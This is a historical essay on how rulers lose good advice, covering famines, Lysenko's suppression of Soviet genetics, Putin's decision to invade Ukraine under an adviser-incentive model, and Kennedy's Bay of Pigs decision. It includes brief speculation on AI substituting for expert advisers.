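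The Irish famine of the 1840s seriously challenges the idea that publicity prevents famine. Newspapers in Ireland and Britain covered it extensively, yet about a million people died. Sen can answer that Ireland was not an independent democracy, since it was governed from London and few of its people could vote. But that answer implies that publicity alone is not enough. It can stop a government from claiming ignorance, but making the government act usually takes voters or rivals who can remove it.

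China also avoided another famine after 1962 without a free press. The state took a much smaller share of the harvest for the next two decades and imported grain for much of that time. This shows that an authoritarian government can learn from a catastrophe, which is consistent with Sen, who did not claim that only democracies can prevent famine. But the new policies never faced quite the same test, because no later harvest fell as sharply as the one in 1959.

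## Soviet genetics under Lysenko: why physicists could object and biologists could not

In August 1948 Stalin's government made Lysenko's theory of heredity official and ended open genetics research in a country that had been among the leaders of the field. Many biologists who had objected lost their jobs. Physicists also faced ideological attacks from the government, but they kept their theories, and some later helped to bring genetics back.

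By the 1930s geneticists had established that organisms inherit traits through genes, discrete units carried on chromosomes. What happens to a plant during its life does not normally change the genes it passes on. A breeder can therefore improve wheat by crossing plants and selecting the best offspring, but cannot expect seeds to inherit the effects of the conditions in which the parent plant grew.

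Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promoted vernalization, which meant chilling winter wheat seeds so that farmers could sow them in spring and avoid losing the crop to frost. Chilling does speed up a plant's development, but earlier researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko also claimed that the change became hereditary. He and his main ally, Isai Prezent, went on to reject genes altogether and argued that farmers could "retrain" plants. They called this Michurinism after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main ideas were quite different.

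### How Lysenko won

The most prominent Soviet geneticist was Nikolai Vavilov, who had collected seeds in about 50 countries. A British visitor in 1925 found that Vavilov ran 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Vavilov had the government's support but could not match Lysenko's promises. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new variety, while Lysenko said he needed two or three.

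*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the Soviet government stopped listening to expert advice. In 1929 four leading specialists called vernalization promising but advised thorough testing first. The government ordered farms to start using it in 1931 anyway. By 1935 it had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because it reduced the share of seeds that sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies for the problems, an explanation that appealed to Stalin as he began his campaign of terror.

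Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and Lysenko became the academy's president. In 1939 he and Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was making Soviet science look persecuted. The police arrested Vavilov the next year. A court sentenced him to death, the authorities changed the sentence to 20 years, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

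Genetics survived for a few more years. Schools still taught it, biologists criticised Lysenko at conferences, and after the war scientists sent many complaints to the party's Central Committee. In April 1948 even Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised science, spoke against Lysenko. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks Lysenko had almost lost by then and saved himself by appealing directly to Stalin. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to win. Stalin had told him the previous October that the future belonged to Michurin, and had long believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. Stalin also needed someone to blame for another famine, and Lysenko was promising wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about 20 times the usual figure.

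About 700 people attended the Academy of Agricultural Sciences meeting from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin himself had edited the speech Lysenko gave there. Where Lysenko claimed that all science was based on class, Stalin wrote "Ha ha! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?" (Baxter 2009, *We can always shoot them later*, a review of Ethan Pollock's book on Stalin and science). So Marxist doctrine alone does not explain why Stalin rejected genetics.

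Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once, and four more did so later. Joseph Rapoport refused, so the party expelled him, and he did not return to science for another ten years.

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Michurinism. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains they used for research. That autumn 127 teachers lost their jobs, 66 of them professors. In all, several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership positions.

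### The damage to research and farming

The harm to research was severe and spread beyond genetics. Soviet students had no new genetics textbook until 1963, ten years after the discovery of the structure of DNA. At meetings in 1950, speakers praised one biologist who claimed to have seen cells emerge from unstructured living matter and another who claimed that viruses turned into bacteria.

Still, scfh.ru's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia* overstates the losses when it claims that by the mid-1950s the country had no geneticists left to save. Some had kept posts in the Academy of Sciences, a separate and more prestigious body, and others had found work in different fields. Most of the executions, which people tend to conflate with the dismissals, came in the purges of the 1930s, when the police were arresting people in every profession. Nobody knows exactly how many geneticists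 died. The 1948 session mainly ended biologists' careers, although at least three took their own lives.

Lysenko's damage to farming is harder to measure, because drought and the forced merging of farms into collectives also held harvests down. Collectivisation, grain seizures and crop failure were the main causes of the 1932–33 famine, which killed about six million people before Lysenko had much power. The post-war famine killed about two million after a ruinous war and a drought. Popular accounts sometimes blame Lysenko for the famines, but the stronger link is that the famines helped him rise, because desperate officials wanted quick results.

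Farmers also kept some of the benefits of genetics. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the 1948 session he said he had followed Michurinist principles. Other leading breeders made similar claims while continuing to rely on Vavilov's work. These claims protected useful research, but they probably also helped Lysenko, because officials who saw good wheat could credit his theory.

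### The physics conference that never met

Party philosophers had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics for years as "idealist", meaning that the theories seemed to make the physical world depend on the mind. In late 1948 the minister of higher education proposed a national conference on the problem. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai's brother, edited the proposal to give the Academy's physicists a part in the conference.

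Kojevnikov's archival account of the preparations for the conference shows that much of the quarrel was about jobs. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy's physicists, who controlled journals and money, and saw Lysenko's victory as a chance to attack them. The organising committee met 41 times in three months. The university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents, searched books and lectures for idealism, and accused leading academicians, most of them Jewish, of lacking patriotism. By mid-March 1949 the committee had printed invitations, allotted places to 600 participants and drafted a resolution condemning Lev Landau and several other well-known physicists. The conference was due to open on 21 March but never took place.

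Physicists have long credited the atomic bomb with saving their field from a purge. In their story, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb project and had run the secret police, suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, that quantum mechanics and relativity be purged. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both theories. Beria told Stalin, who called off a planned physics conference and, in one version, said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

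The evidence for this conversation is thin. Ludwik Kowalski posted a version online that came from the physicist Kruglyakov, who had heard it from Kurchatov's deputy. Kojevnikov found no document to support it. He adds that Kurchatov was not yet in a strong position, because the first Soviet bomb test came only in August 1949.

The surviving records suggest something more mundane. On 2 April the minister asked the party's Secretariat to move the conference to 10 May. The party's head of propaganda also recommended a delay but left out the new date, and the Secretariat approved his wording, apparently without much thought. Nobody ever set another date. Kojevnikov suspects that Sergei Vavilov quietly arranged this. His signature was missing from the request, and he seems to have been in the room on other business when the Secretariat decided. This is also an inference, and other historians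 have proposed different explanations:

- Officials may have worried about secrecy if so many physicists met.
- The Academy's physicists may have gained enough ground in the last committee meetings to make the conference useless to their opponents.
- Vavilov may have traded a senior post for the cancellation.

Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, defends the traditional view, arguing that physicists used their importance to the bomb to resist ideological pressure throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and that this saved physics from the fate of biology. Baxter concedes that the records give no explicit reason for the cancellation but thinks the need for a bomb makes the reason obvious. The lack of documents doesn't disprove the story, since a private talk between Beria and Stalin might well have left no record.

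The historians also disagree about how much danger physics was in. According to Kojevnikov, nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism, and the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning a theory. He adds that the critics avoided people in the bomb project. That would support a modest version of Vizgin's argument, but the protection was incomplete at best, since it did not cover Landau, who was doing calculations for the bomb.

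### Fields that had no bomb

Some sciences without military value fared better than genetics, which suggests that military value was not the only protection. In December 1948 a conference in Leningrad condemned the theory of an expanding universe as reactionary. Yet *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) finds that Soviet astronomy had no purge and no Lysenko, and that the party cared much less about cosmology than about genetics. In linguistics, Stalin intervened in 1950 against the anti-Western school and in favour of traditional, international scholarship.

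Besides having no role in building the atomic bomb, genetics was unusual because it mattered to the food supply, Stalin had his own opinions about it, and Lysenko was offering him an alternative to it.

Weapons work did not protect everything a physicist said. *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) argues that cosmologists lacked the "nuclear shield" for thirty years. In January 1956 two party officials complained in a memo about a session on relativity. The speakers had included Evgeny Lifshitz, as well as Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg, who had both contributed to nuclear weapons by then. *Cosmology* (2026) quotes the officials' charge that Lifshitz's talk contained "serious ideological errors".

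### How genetics came back

Lysenko's position began to weaken while Stalin was still alive. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) shows that Lysenko faced harsh criticism inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. In 1952 a botanical journal attacked his ideas with Stalin's permission. But after Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises of bigger harvests.

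In October 1955 three biologists organised a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. More than 300 scientists signed, including the physicists Landau, Ginzburg and Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the following year but remained Khrushchev's adviser. *Traits*, a recollection of the mathematician A. D. Alexandrov, recounts that Kurchatov personally gave Khrushchev a letter from physicists in support of genetics. It dates this to 1953, so either this was an earlier letter or the recollection is mistaken.

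Physicists also gave geneticists somewhere to work. Hiroshi Ichikawa's *ルィセンコ覇権に抗して* ("Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony") draws on the Academy of Sciences' minutes to show that genetics returned to the Academy's agenda because the nuclear programme needed research on how radiation affects living things. *The push-back against state interference in science* describes how scientists set up genetics laboratories under the cover of nuclear physics. Several opened inside the Academy's physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, and a new genetics institute opened in Novosibirsk.

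*Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) recounts that the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb, publicly defended genetics. But Khrushchev praised Lysenko again in June 1959 and rebuked Nikolai Dubinin, the director of the Novosibirsk institute.

In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences considered Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko, for full membership. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told the members that Nuzhdin and Lysenko shared responsibility for the backwardness of Soviet biology and the persecution of real scientists. The members then rejected Nuzhdin in a secret ballot. In July Khrushchev threatened to break up the Academy, but Sakharov kept his job.

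Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. Pollock argues that the party fully rejected Lysenko's promises only then. In 1965 Lysenko lost control of the Academy's genetics institute. But the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978, and scholars could not safely criticise Lysenko in public until the mid-1980s.

The physicists' importance made it safer for them to speak, and their protests kept criticism of Lysenko going. The shelter they provided also meant that Soviet genetics had people and laboratories to restart with. But in about ten years of trying, they failed to change Khrushchev's mind.

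### Experts whom rulers cannot replace

Soviet scientists had some influence over the politicians who controlled them. Kojevnikov (1999) argues that they had access in practice to political decisions, though officials found this awkward to admit. The claim that leaders listen to people whose work they need fits the physicists fairly well. But the country also needed the geneticists, whose wheat and rye farmers had sown on millions of hectares. Stalin thought he had a better substitute, so he did not protect them.

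A simple model makes the difference clearer. Let *V* be what a ruler believes a group of experts is worth, *S* what the ruler believes a substitute would deliver, and *c* the trouble the experts cause by objecting. The ruler does better by putting up with them if

*V* − *S* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 100 for both groups and *c* is 20. Nobody else can build a bomb, so *S* is 5 for the physicists. The difference *V* − *S* is 95, which is well above *c*, so they are safe. Lysenko promises more than the geneticists do, so Stalin sets *S* at 120 for them, and the difference is −20. If Lysenko's methods were really worth 10, the correct difference was 90, and Stalin gave up something valuable even by his own standards. In this model, experts' safety depends on how much the ruler thinks the alternative is worth, and Stalin overestimated it.

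Mistakes about wheat were also harder to expose than mistakes about bombs. A failed bomb test was obvious, but a poor harvest could be blamed on the weather, farm managers or saboteurs, which was the explanation Lysenko preferred.

The model leaves out coercion. A ruler can lock experts up and still use their skills. From 1946 a secret laboratory in the Urals employed scientists brought from prison camps, including the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who studied the effects of radiation there. Sakharov could not refuse when Beria personally proposed moving him to full-time weapons work, according to sakharov.space. Pyotr Kapitza, a future Nobel laureate, clashed with Beria over how to run the bomb project and lost his institute in 1946, though he was never arrested.

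Many other valuable scientists served the state without objecting in public. Sergei Vavilov endorsed Lysenko's theory in 1948, five years after his brother had died in prison, and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology. In his diary he called it all "sad and shameful". Being hard to replace still gave him some room to limit the damage quietly. His compromise let the Academy of Sciences handle its own dismissals, and the Academy lost fewer biologists than the universities did.

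Sakharov's later life suggests that this kind of protection can run out. After his essay criticising Soviet policy appeared abroad in 1968, the government barred him from secret work, and in 1980 it exiled him to Gorky. By then the country had other people who could design its weapons. But *c* had also risen, because he was challenging the political system rather than a theory of heredity, so we can't tell from his case which change mattered more.

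If AI could do the work of such experts, *S* would approach *V*, and a ruler would lose very little by dismissing an objector. This is an inference from a simple model and one country's history, and nobody has yet seen it happen. Unlike Lysenko, the AI would also be good at the job. Lysenko's failures accumulated until even Stalin heard about them, but a ruler whose AI-designed weapons worked would get no such warning.

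The greater loss might be the criticism experts offer outside the fields they were hired to work in. The Soviet state wanted physicists to build bombs and did not welcome their defence of genetics. An AI system might answer a ruler's questions about genetics honestly, and could have found the flaws in Lysenko's trials within days. But in 1929 four specialists told the government to test vernalization before using it, and the government went ahead without the tests.

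## Russia's invasion of Ukraine: a model of how rulers lose good advice

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin had been in power for two decades and had several intelligence services and a Security Council to advise him. His plan still assumed that Ukraine would put up little organised resistance. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have built a mathematical model of how a ruler with so many advisers can get such bad advice. The public evidence about the decision to invade is patchy, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

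### A meeting on television

Three days before the invasion, Putin gathered his senior officials at the Kremlin and asked whether Russia should recognise Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine, as independent states. He did not ask whether to invade. He stressed that he had not discussed anything with anyone in advance, according to the official transcript (President of Russia, *Security Council meeting*, 2022).

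The officials Putin called on supported recognition, but a few differed over timing. Nikolai Patrushev, the council's secretary, suggested first giving the United States two or three days to stop the fighting, though he expected it to refuse. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, agreed that the West could have a last chance. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin became so flustered that he supported making the regions part of Russia, and Putin reminded him that nobody was discussing that. When Dmitry Kozak, who had been negotiating over the regions, tried to bring up annexing them, Putin cut him off. Later Putin asked whether anyone held a different view, and nobody offered one.

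Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, reported small diplomatic progress and a meeting with his American counterpart planned for 24 February, which turned out to be the day of the invasion. Naryshkin dismissed talk of an invasion as American propaganda. They may have been keeping up a public story, or they may not have known that an invasion was coming.

The meeting is weak evidence of how Putin decided, but better evidence of how his officials behaved in front of him. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) calls it highly choreographed, and the journalists Osborn and Trevelyan thought it was meant to make him look like a leader carefully weighing the evidence. In The Moscow Times' *The Personal Politics of Putin's Security Council Meeting*, Mark Galeotti recalls an unnamed former Russian intelligence officer saying that "you do not bring bad news to the tsar's table".

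### Who helped to decide

Accounts of how Putin actually made the decision contradict each other, and nearly all rely on anonymous sources. Turan's *Bloomberg sources told how and with whom Putin made the decision* (2022) relays a report that he decided with Patrushev, the defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s FSB, NSDC chiefs main ideologists of Ukraine war* relays an account from *The Times* in which Patrushev and Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the Federal Security Service (FSB), pressed for war while Shoigu hesitated. In UnHerd's *The inside story on Putin's decision to invade*, an unnamed acquaintance says Putin believed what Shoigu and Gerasimov told him about how quickly they would take Kyiv.

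The accounts at least agree that the circle was tiny. According to DW, Putin's extreme precautions against COVID-19 had also reduced the number of people who could speak to him in person.

Even so, some warnings reached this circle. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, researchers found that the head of foreign intelligence had asked Putin to delay the invasion because his service needed more time, and Putin refused. About three months before the war, CIA director William Burns and the American ambassador also told Patrushev in Moscow that they knew of the plans and that the West would respond severely. Although the Americans already knew, Putin kept hiding his intentions from Russia's own troops, which made it harder for them to prepare, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by Geopolitic.ro (2023).

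### What the intelligence showed

The FSB led much of the planning. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) reports that the FSB apparently received orders in July 2021 to prepare an occupation, and that its Ukraine section grew from about two dozen people to over 200. A small group of planners hoped to repeat the 2014 seizure of Crimea, when Ukrainian forces had not fought back. The invading columns lacked fuel, ammunition and protection from air attack, which suggests that nobody had seriously planned for a long war. The report, by researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, relies on captured documents and interviews with Ukrainian officials, most of them unnamed.

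The FSB also commissioned opinion surveys in Ukraine in February 2022. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* describes the results, which two of the same researchers saw through the Ukrainian authorities. Only 27% of Ukrainians trusted the presidency, and 40% said they would not defend the country. But 68% trusted the army, and 51% thought it could repel an invasion.

These figures did not show that an occupation would be easy, though a planner who wanted good news could find some in them. In a January poll by a company with close ties to the FSB, 48% of respondents said they were ready to defend Ukraine, according to Orange News's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. Ukraine had very roughly 30 million adults, so even if only one in ten of that 48% meant it, the country would have had well over a million defenders.

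Ukrainian and Western officials told the *Post* that the FSB nevertheless kept assuring the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome a takeover. The officials could not say whether its analysts had misread the country or had understood it but failed to pass that on. The *Post*'s article, *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed*, cautions that Ukraine's security services have an interest in discrediting Russia's, but adds that Western officials corroborated key details. Watling and colleagues also found signs that Russian agencies routinely exaggerate their successes to superiors, as quoted in The Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023).

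Two weeks into the war, Burns told Congress on the record that Putin and his top advisers had underestimated the Ukrainian military, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, agreed, RFE/RL reported. Both represented a government that opposed the invasion, but the course of the war supports their assessment.

### Why a ruler might prefer a worse adviser

Despite its title, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, offer a theory of how autocracies decay and not a theory of war. A small example with invented numbers gives the main idea. A ruler can hire a competent adviser, who makes a serious error 10% of the time and betrays the ruler 15% of the time, or a loyal one, who errs 30% of the time and betrays 5% of the time. If an error costs the ruler *E* and overthrow costs *S*, the expected costs are

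competent adviser: 0.10*E* + 0.15*S*

loyal adviser: 0.30*E* + 0.05*S*.

The ruler does better with the loyal adviser when 0.10*S* is more than 0.20*E*, which means *S* is more than 2*E*. Let *E* be 10. A ruler who could lose power and retire in peace might put *S* at 15, which makes his expected loss 3.25 with the competent adviser and 3.75 with the loyal one. If he then jails or kills some rivals, their friends will want revenge, and *S* might rise to 50. His expected loss is then 8.5 with the competent adviser and 5.5 with the loyal one. He switches to the loyal adviser and makes three times as many errors, although each choice was rational.

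In the full model Egorov and Sonin derive the risk of betrayal instead of assuming it. The players are a ruler, an adviser and an opponent, and each round goes as follows:

1. The ruler picks an adviser of any competence, from one who can only guess whether the regime is vulnerable to one who always knows.
2. An opponent challenges the ruler. If the ruler has killed the previous opponent, there may be no challenge this time.
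3. The adviser receives a signal about whether the ruler is vulnerable, learns what the opponent would pay for a betrayal, and reports to the ruler honestly or dishonestly.
4. The ruler chooses a safe policy, which is costly, or a risky one, which is free. The ruler loses power only if the regime is vulnerable and the policy is risky.
5. The winner decides whether to execute the loser.

An adviser betrays the ruler by hiding a danger. If the opponent wins, the adviser collects a reward *R*. If the ruler survives, the adviser is in serious trouble. An adviser who sees danger will therefore lie only if

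*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / *qθ*] × (*w* + *π*),

where *w* is the adviser's wage, *π* the punishment for lying, *q* the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and *θ* the adviser's competence, meaning the chance that the signal is right. Take a *q* of one half, a wage of 1 and a punishment of 4. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will lie for a reward of about 1.6, while one who is right 60% of the time wants about 4.3. The better adviser is no greedier than the other, just more certain that the ruler will fall.

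Repression matters because it changes a ruler's reputation. A ruler who has already executed one opponent gives up nothing by executing the next, so any successor has good reason to kill that ruler, who might otherwise return to power and kill again. Because losing power could mean death, the ruler picks a less competent adviser. Egorov and Sonin prove that when the same conditions allow both a peaceful and a repressive pattern of rule, advisers are at least as competent in the peaceful one. One such peaceful pattern existed in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once and General Santa Anna came back at least five times.

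### How well the model fits Putin

Egorov argues in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that Putin's economic policies were relatively sound in his first term, when he did not squander Russia's oil windfall, but that his decisions got worse as staying in power became more important to him. In line with this account, Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

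But in the equations, a less competent adviser mostly makes the ruler too cautious, whereas Putin was reckless. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the rewards for betrayal follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2, so that small rewards are common and large ones rare. With the 90% adviser, the ruler loses power in 26% of contests and takes needless precautions in 3%. With the 60% adviser, the ruler is safer, losing power in 23%, but takes needless precautions in 18%. Egorov and Sonin reason that people who are poor at judging threats to the ruler will also give poor advice on other matters, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

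The model also leaves out flattery. Egorov speaks of "yes-men", but the model's loyal advisers honestly report a poor signal. If FSB officers understood Ukraine and told the Kremlin what it wanted to hear, they behaved more like the officials who sent in false harvest reports during the Great Leap Forward. Hiring cleverer people would help little in that case unless they could also deliver bad news safely.

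### Ideology, a gamble or an ordinary mistake

Putin may have invaded mainly because of what he believed about Ukraine. In his *Address to the People of Russia on the Donbas Problem*, given on the day of the Security Council meeting, Putin (2022) described Ukraine as an inalienable part of Russia's own history and culture. Brewminate's *Russian Imperialism* argues that his ideas were an essential cause of the war, and that an increasingly personal dictatorship let him act on them. Ideology explains much better than Egorov and Sonin's model why he wanted Ukraine. It may also help explain the bad forecast, since someone who thinks Ukrainians are really Russians may not expect them to fight Russia.

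Putin may also have understood the risk and taken it. If a ruler gains *V* from victory and loses *L* from failure, attacking makes sense when the chance of success is above *L*/(*V* + *L*). That threshold is 50% when *V* equals *L*, but only 25% when *V* is three times *L*. So a ruler who wanted Ukraine badly enough might have attacked even with accurate intelligence.

Russian leaders had certainly considered some of the risks. The prime minister told the Security Council that the government had spent months preparing for the consequences of recognition, and former president Dmitry Medvedev predicted that the West would eventually tire of the confrontation and ask for talks. But the invading columns brought too little fuel for a war that might last months, which is evidence that the invasion was not a fully informed gamble.

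The strongest objection to blaming Putin's advisers is that many well-informed outsiders also misjudged Ukraine's strength. The two RUSI researchers who had read the FSB's surveys still wrote, as the invasion began, that Russia could defeat Ukraine's armed forces, and worried that Ukrainians had too much faith in their army. *How Western intelligence agencies helped Vladimir Putin*, an opinion piece, argues that the West was slow to send weapons because it believed Russia could march into Kyiv with ease. An honest and competent Russian adviser might have made the same military forecast.

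Outsiders did better at assessing what would follow a Russian victory. The same RUSI article warned that occupying Ukraine could prove exceedingly difficult and that air attacks tend to stiffen resistance. Many analysts had thought Putin was bluffing because a real war looked likely to do Russia so much harm. Although he did invade, they were largely right about why he shouldn't. So a good adviser in early 2022 could have told Putin that he might well take Kyiv and still regret invading.

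Such misjudgements can also happen without a dictator. RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* blames Russia's intelligence failures on outdated Soviet attitudes, which could mislead even an adviser who didn't fear the ruler. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States, a democracy, drastically underestimated the cost of its 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Putin's case, ideology and poor advice probably reinforced each other, but there is too little public evidence to say which mattered more.

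### A ruler with nothing to fear

Egorov and Sonin's model is about rulers who worry about losing power, so its implications for a ruler who does not are less clear. Their earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, concluded that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially prone to give up competence for loyalty. If so, a secure ruler should be able to risk appointing capable advisers.

The newer model supports this, up to a point. If *q*, the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, falls from 50% to 1%, the price at which the adviser who is right 90% of the time would lie rises from 1.6 to 56 times the wage, because the opponent will almost certainly lose. The ruler can mostly rely on this adviser's honesty.

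However, the ruler also has less reason to listen. When the adviser warns of danger, the chance that the warning is correct is

*qθ* / [*qθ* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*)] = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8%.

If the safe policy is a tenth as bad for the ruler as losing power, the ruler does better to ignore the warning. With a *q* of 50%, the same warning would be right 90% of the time and worth following. So security can make a ruler's advisers honest and also give the ruler a good reason to disregard them.

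This calculation covers only warnings about threats to the ruler. A secure ruler might still want good advice about everything else. In the simpler example, if neither adviser would ever betray the ruler, the expected loss from errors is 0.10*E* with the competent adviser and 0.30*E* with the loyal one, so any ruler who minds errors at all will choose competence. But *E* is the harm an error does to the ruler, not to the country. Almost a million Russians left in the first two years of the war, and Putin was still in power four years after it began. To a completely secure ruler, a disaster that falls on other people matters only as much as the ruler cares about them.

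How a ruler became secure also matters. In the model's repressive patterns of rule, advisers are less competent when repression is more effective at removing challengers. Having fewer challengers makes power more pleasant to hold and so more painful to lose, while the penalty for losing it is still death. A ruler who could expect to survive defeat would be secure in a different sense and would have much less reason to fear talented people.

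In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the main threat to a ruler is an adviser who may try to seize power. Rulers usually choose someone neither too weak nor too able, though more competent rulers will accept more competent deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey. When holding power is extremely lucrative, a ruler may have no regular deputy, like Idi Amin in Uganda, because any deputy would be too tempted to take over.

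Control of advanced AI could be worth more than any office Amin held, so under this model the people who had it might trust hardly anyone. An AI adviser that could not change sides would remove their fear of betrayal, but it would not make them care about errors that harmed only other people.

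## Kennedy's two Cuban decisions: how a small group reopened itself to dissent

In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy let about 1,500 Cuban exiles land at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them in three days. In October 1962 Kennedy and many of the same advisers got Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba without a war. Unlike critics of Mao or Stalin, these advisers did not risk prison for objecting, so terror cannot explain why objections failed in 1961. The psychologist Irving Janis blamed the way the group worked and argued that Kennedy had fixed it by 1962, but later evidence supports only part of this account.

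### Doubts on paper

In 1960, President Eisenhower approved a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) programme to train Cuban guerrillas. It grew into a plan to land a brigade, hold a beachhead and wait for Cubans to rise against Castro. Its budget rose from $4.4 million to $45 million, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

Many officials who knew the plan doubted it. Thomas Mann, who ran Latin American affairs at the State Department, wrote in February 1961 that an uprising large enough for the plan to succeed was unlikely. Without one, he wrote, the United States would have to abandon the brigade, supply it in the mountains or invade. In March Chester Bowles (1961), the department's second-ranking official, put the chance of success at no more than one in three and warned against proceeding "simply because we are wound up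 and cannot stop". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, saw a "fair chance" of success, but only if the invaders won significant local support within two days.

Kennedy had asked to hear such disagreements. According to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave him two papers on 18 February, Mann's and one by Richard Bissell, the CIA official behind the plan. Bundy put Bissell's on top because he thought Kennedy leaned towards Mann. So Kennedy had a strong case against the landing two months before it took place.

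Secrecy kept out people who could have checked the forecast of an uprising. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) describes how the invasion planners set up their own intelligence unit. The Cuba branch's other intelligence section could not check that unit's work because it lacked some of the sources and did not know the invasion plans. The CIA's inspector general later found no intelligence evidence that Cubans would join the invaders in significant numbers. The secrecy worked less well against Castro than against American analysts. Four months before the landing, Cuban agents had reported in detail on the exiles' training in Guatemala and counted about 48 bombers.

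### Why the doubts did not stop the landing

Several critics objected less strongly in person than in writing. On 4 April Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright, an outsider, to a meeting about the plan, and Fulbright spoke against it. According to General Gray's notes of the meeting, Mann now expressed general approval and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, opposed the plan. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, however, describes Kennedy's advisers other than Fulbright as supporting it. Gray wrote his notes in May, after the landing had failed, so it is hard to know how firmly Rusk objected.

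Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, wrote to Kennedy the next day that he opposed the landing, but he thought its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of calling it off. In an earlier memorandum to Kennedy, he had warned that the world would blame the United States and suggested luring Castro into attacking another country first. Kennedy could have read that memorandum as advice to disguise the invasion better.

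Kennedy did try to disguise the American role. In March he rejected a landing near the town of Trinidad because it would make that role too obvious, so the CIA moved the landing to a swampy, thinly populated coast about 100 miles away. The Joint Chiefs thought the new site was feasible but worse, partly because Cubans who wanted to join the invaders would have trouble reaching it. Kennedy had listened to the criticism that was easiest to accommodate, and doing so weakened the plan.

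He also worried about what to do with the brigade. Over lunch on 16 May he told the officials investigating the failure that it had seemed better to let the exiles fight in Cuba than to bring them home, where they would complain that the United States had not supported them. According to Admiral Burke's record, Kennedy had also believed that a defeated brigade could carry on as guerrillas. Yet according to the State Department's summary, when he asked about this on 29 March, Bissell told him the force would have to be withdrawn. Either Kennedy did not take in the answer or somebody reassured him later.

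A calculation with invented values illustrates how much these two beliefs mattered. Suppose success is worth 10 to the president, failure costs 10, and the chance of success is Bowles's one in three. The landing is then worth

⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10 ≈ −3.3.

That is a bad bet, unless being accused of losing his nerve for calling it off would do him more than 3.3 worth of harm. If he thinks the brigade can escape to the mountains, he might count failure as a loss of only 4. The same landing is then worth ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 4 ≈ 0.7, and he should go ahead even if cancelling would do him no harm. So Kennedy could have accepted Bowles's pessimistic odds and still approved the plan.

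The CIA had a different fallback in mind. Gleijeses (1995), in *Ships in the Night*, concludes that the agency and the White House wrongly believed they understood each other. CIA officials assumed that Kennedy would send American troops before he let the brigade lose. Bissell probably also expected Castro to be dead by then, since the CIA was plotting with the Mafia to kill him. The officers planning the invasion did not know about the plot. Because nobody had stated these assumptions, critics could hardly challenge them.

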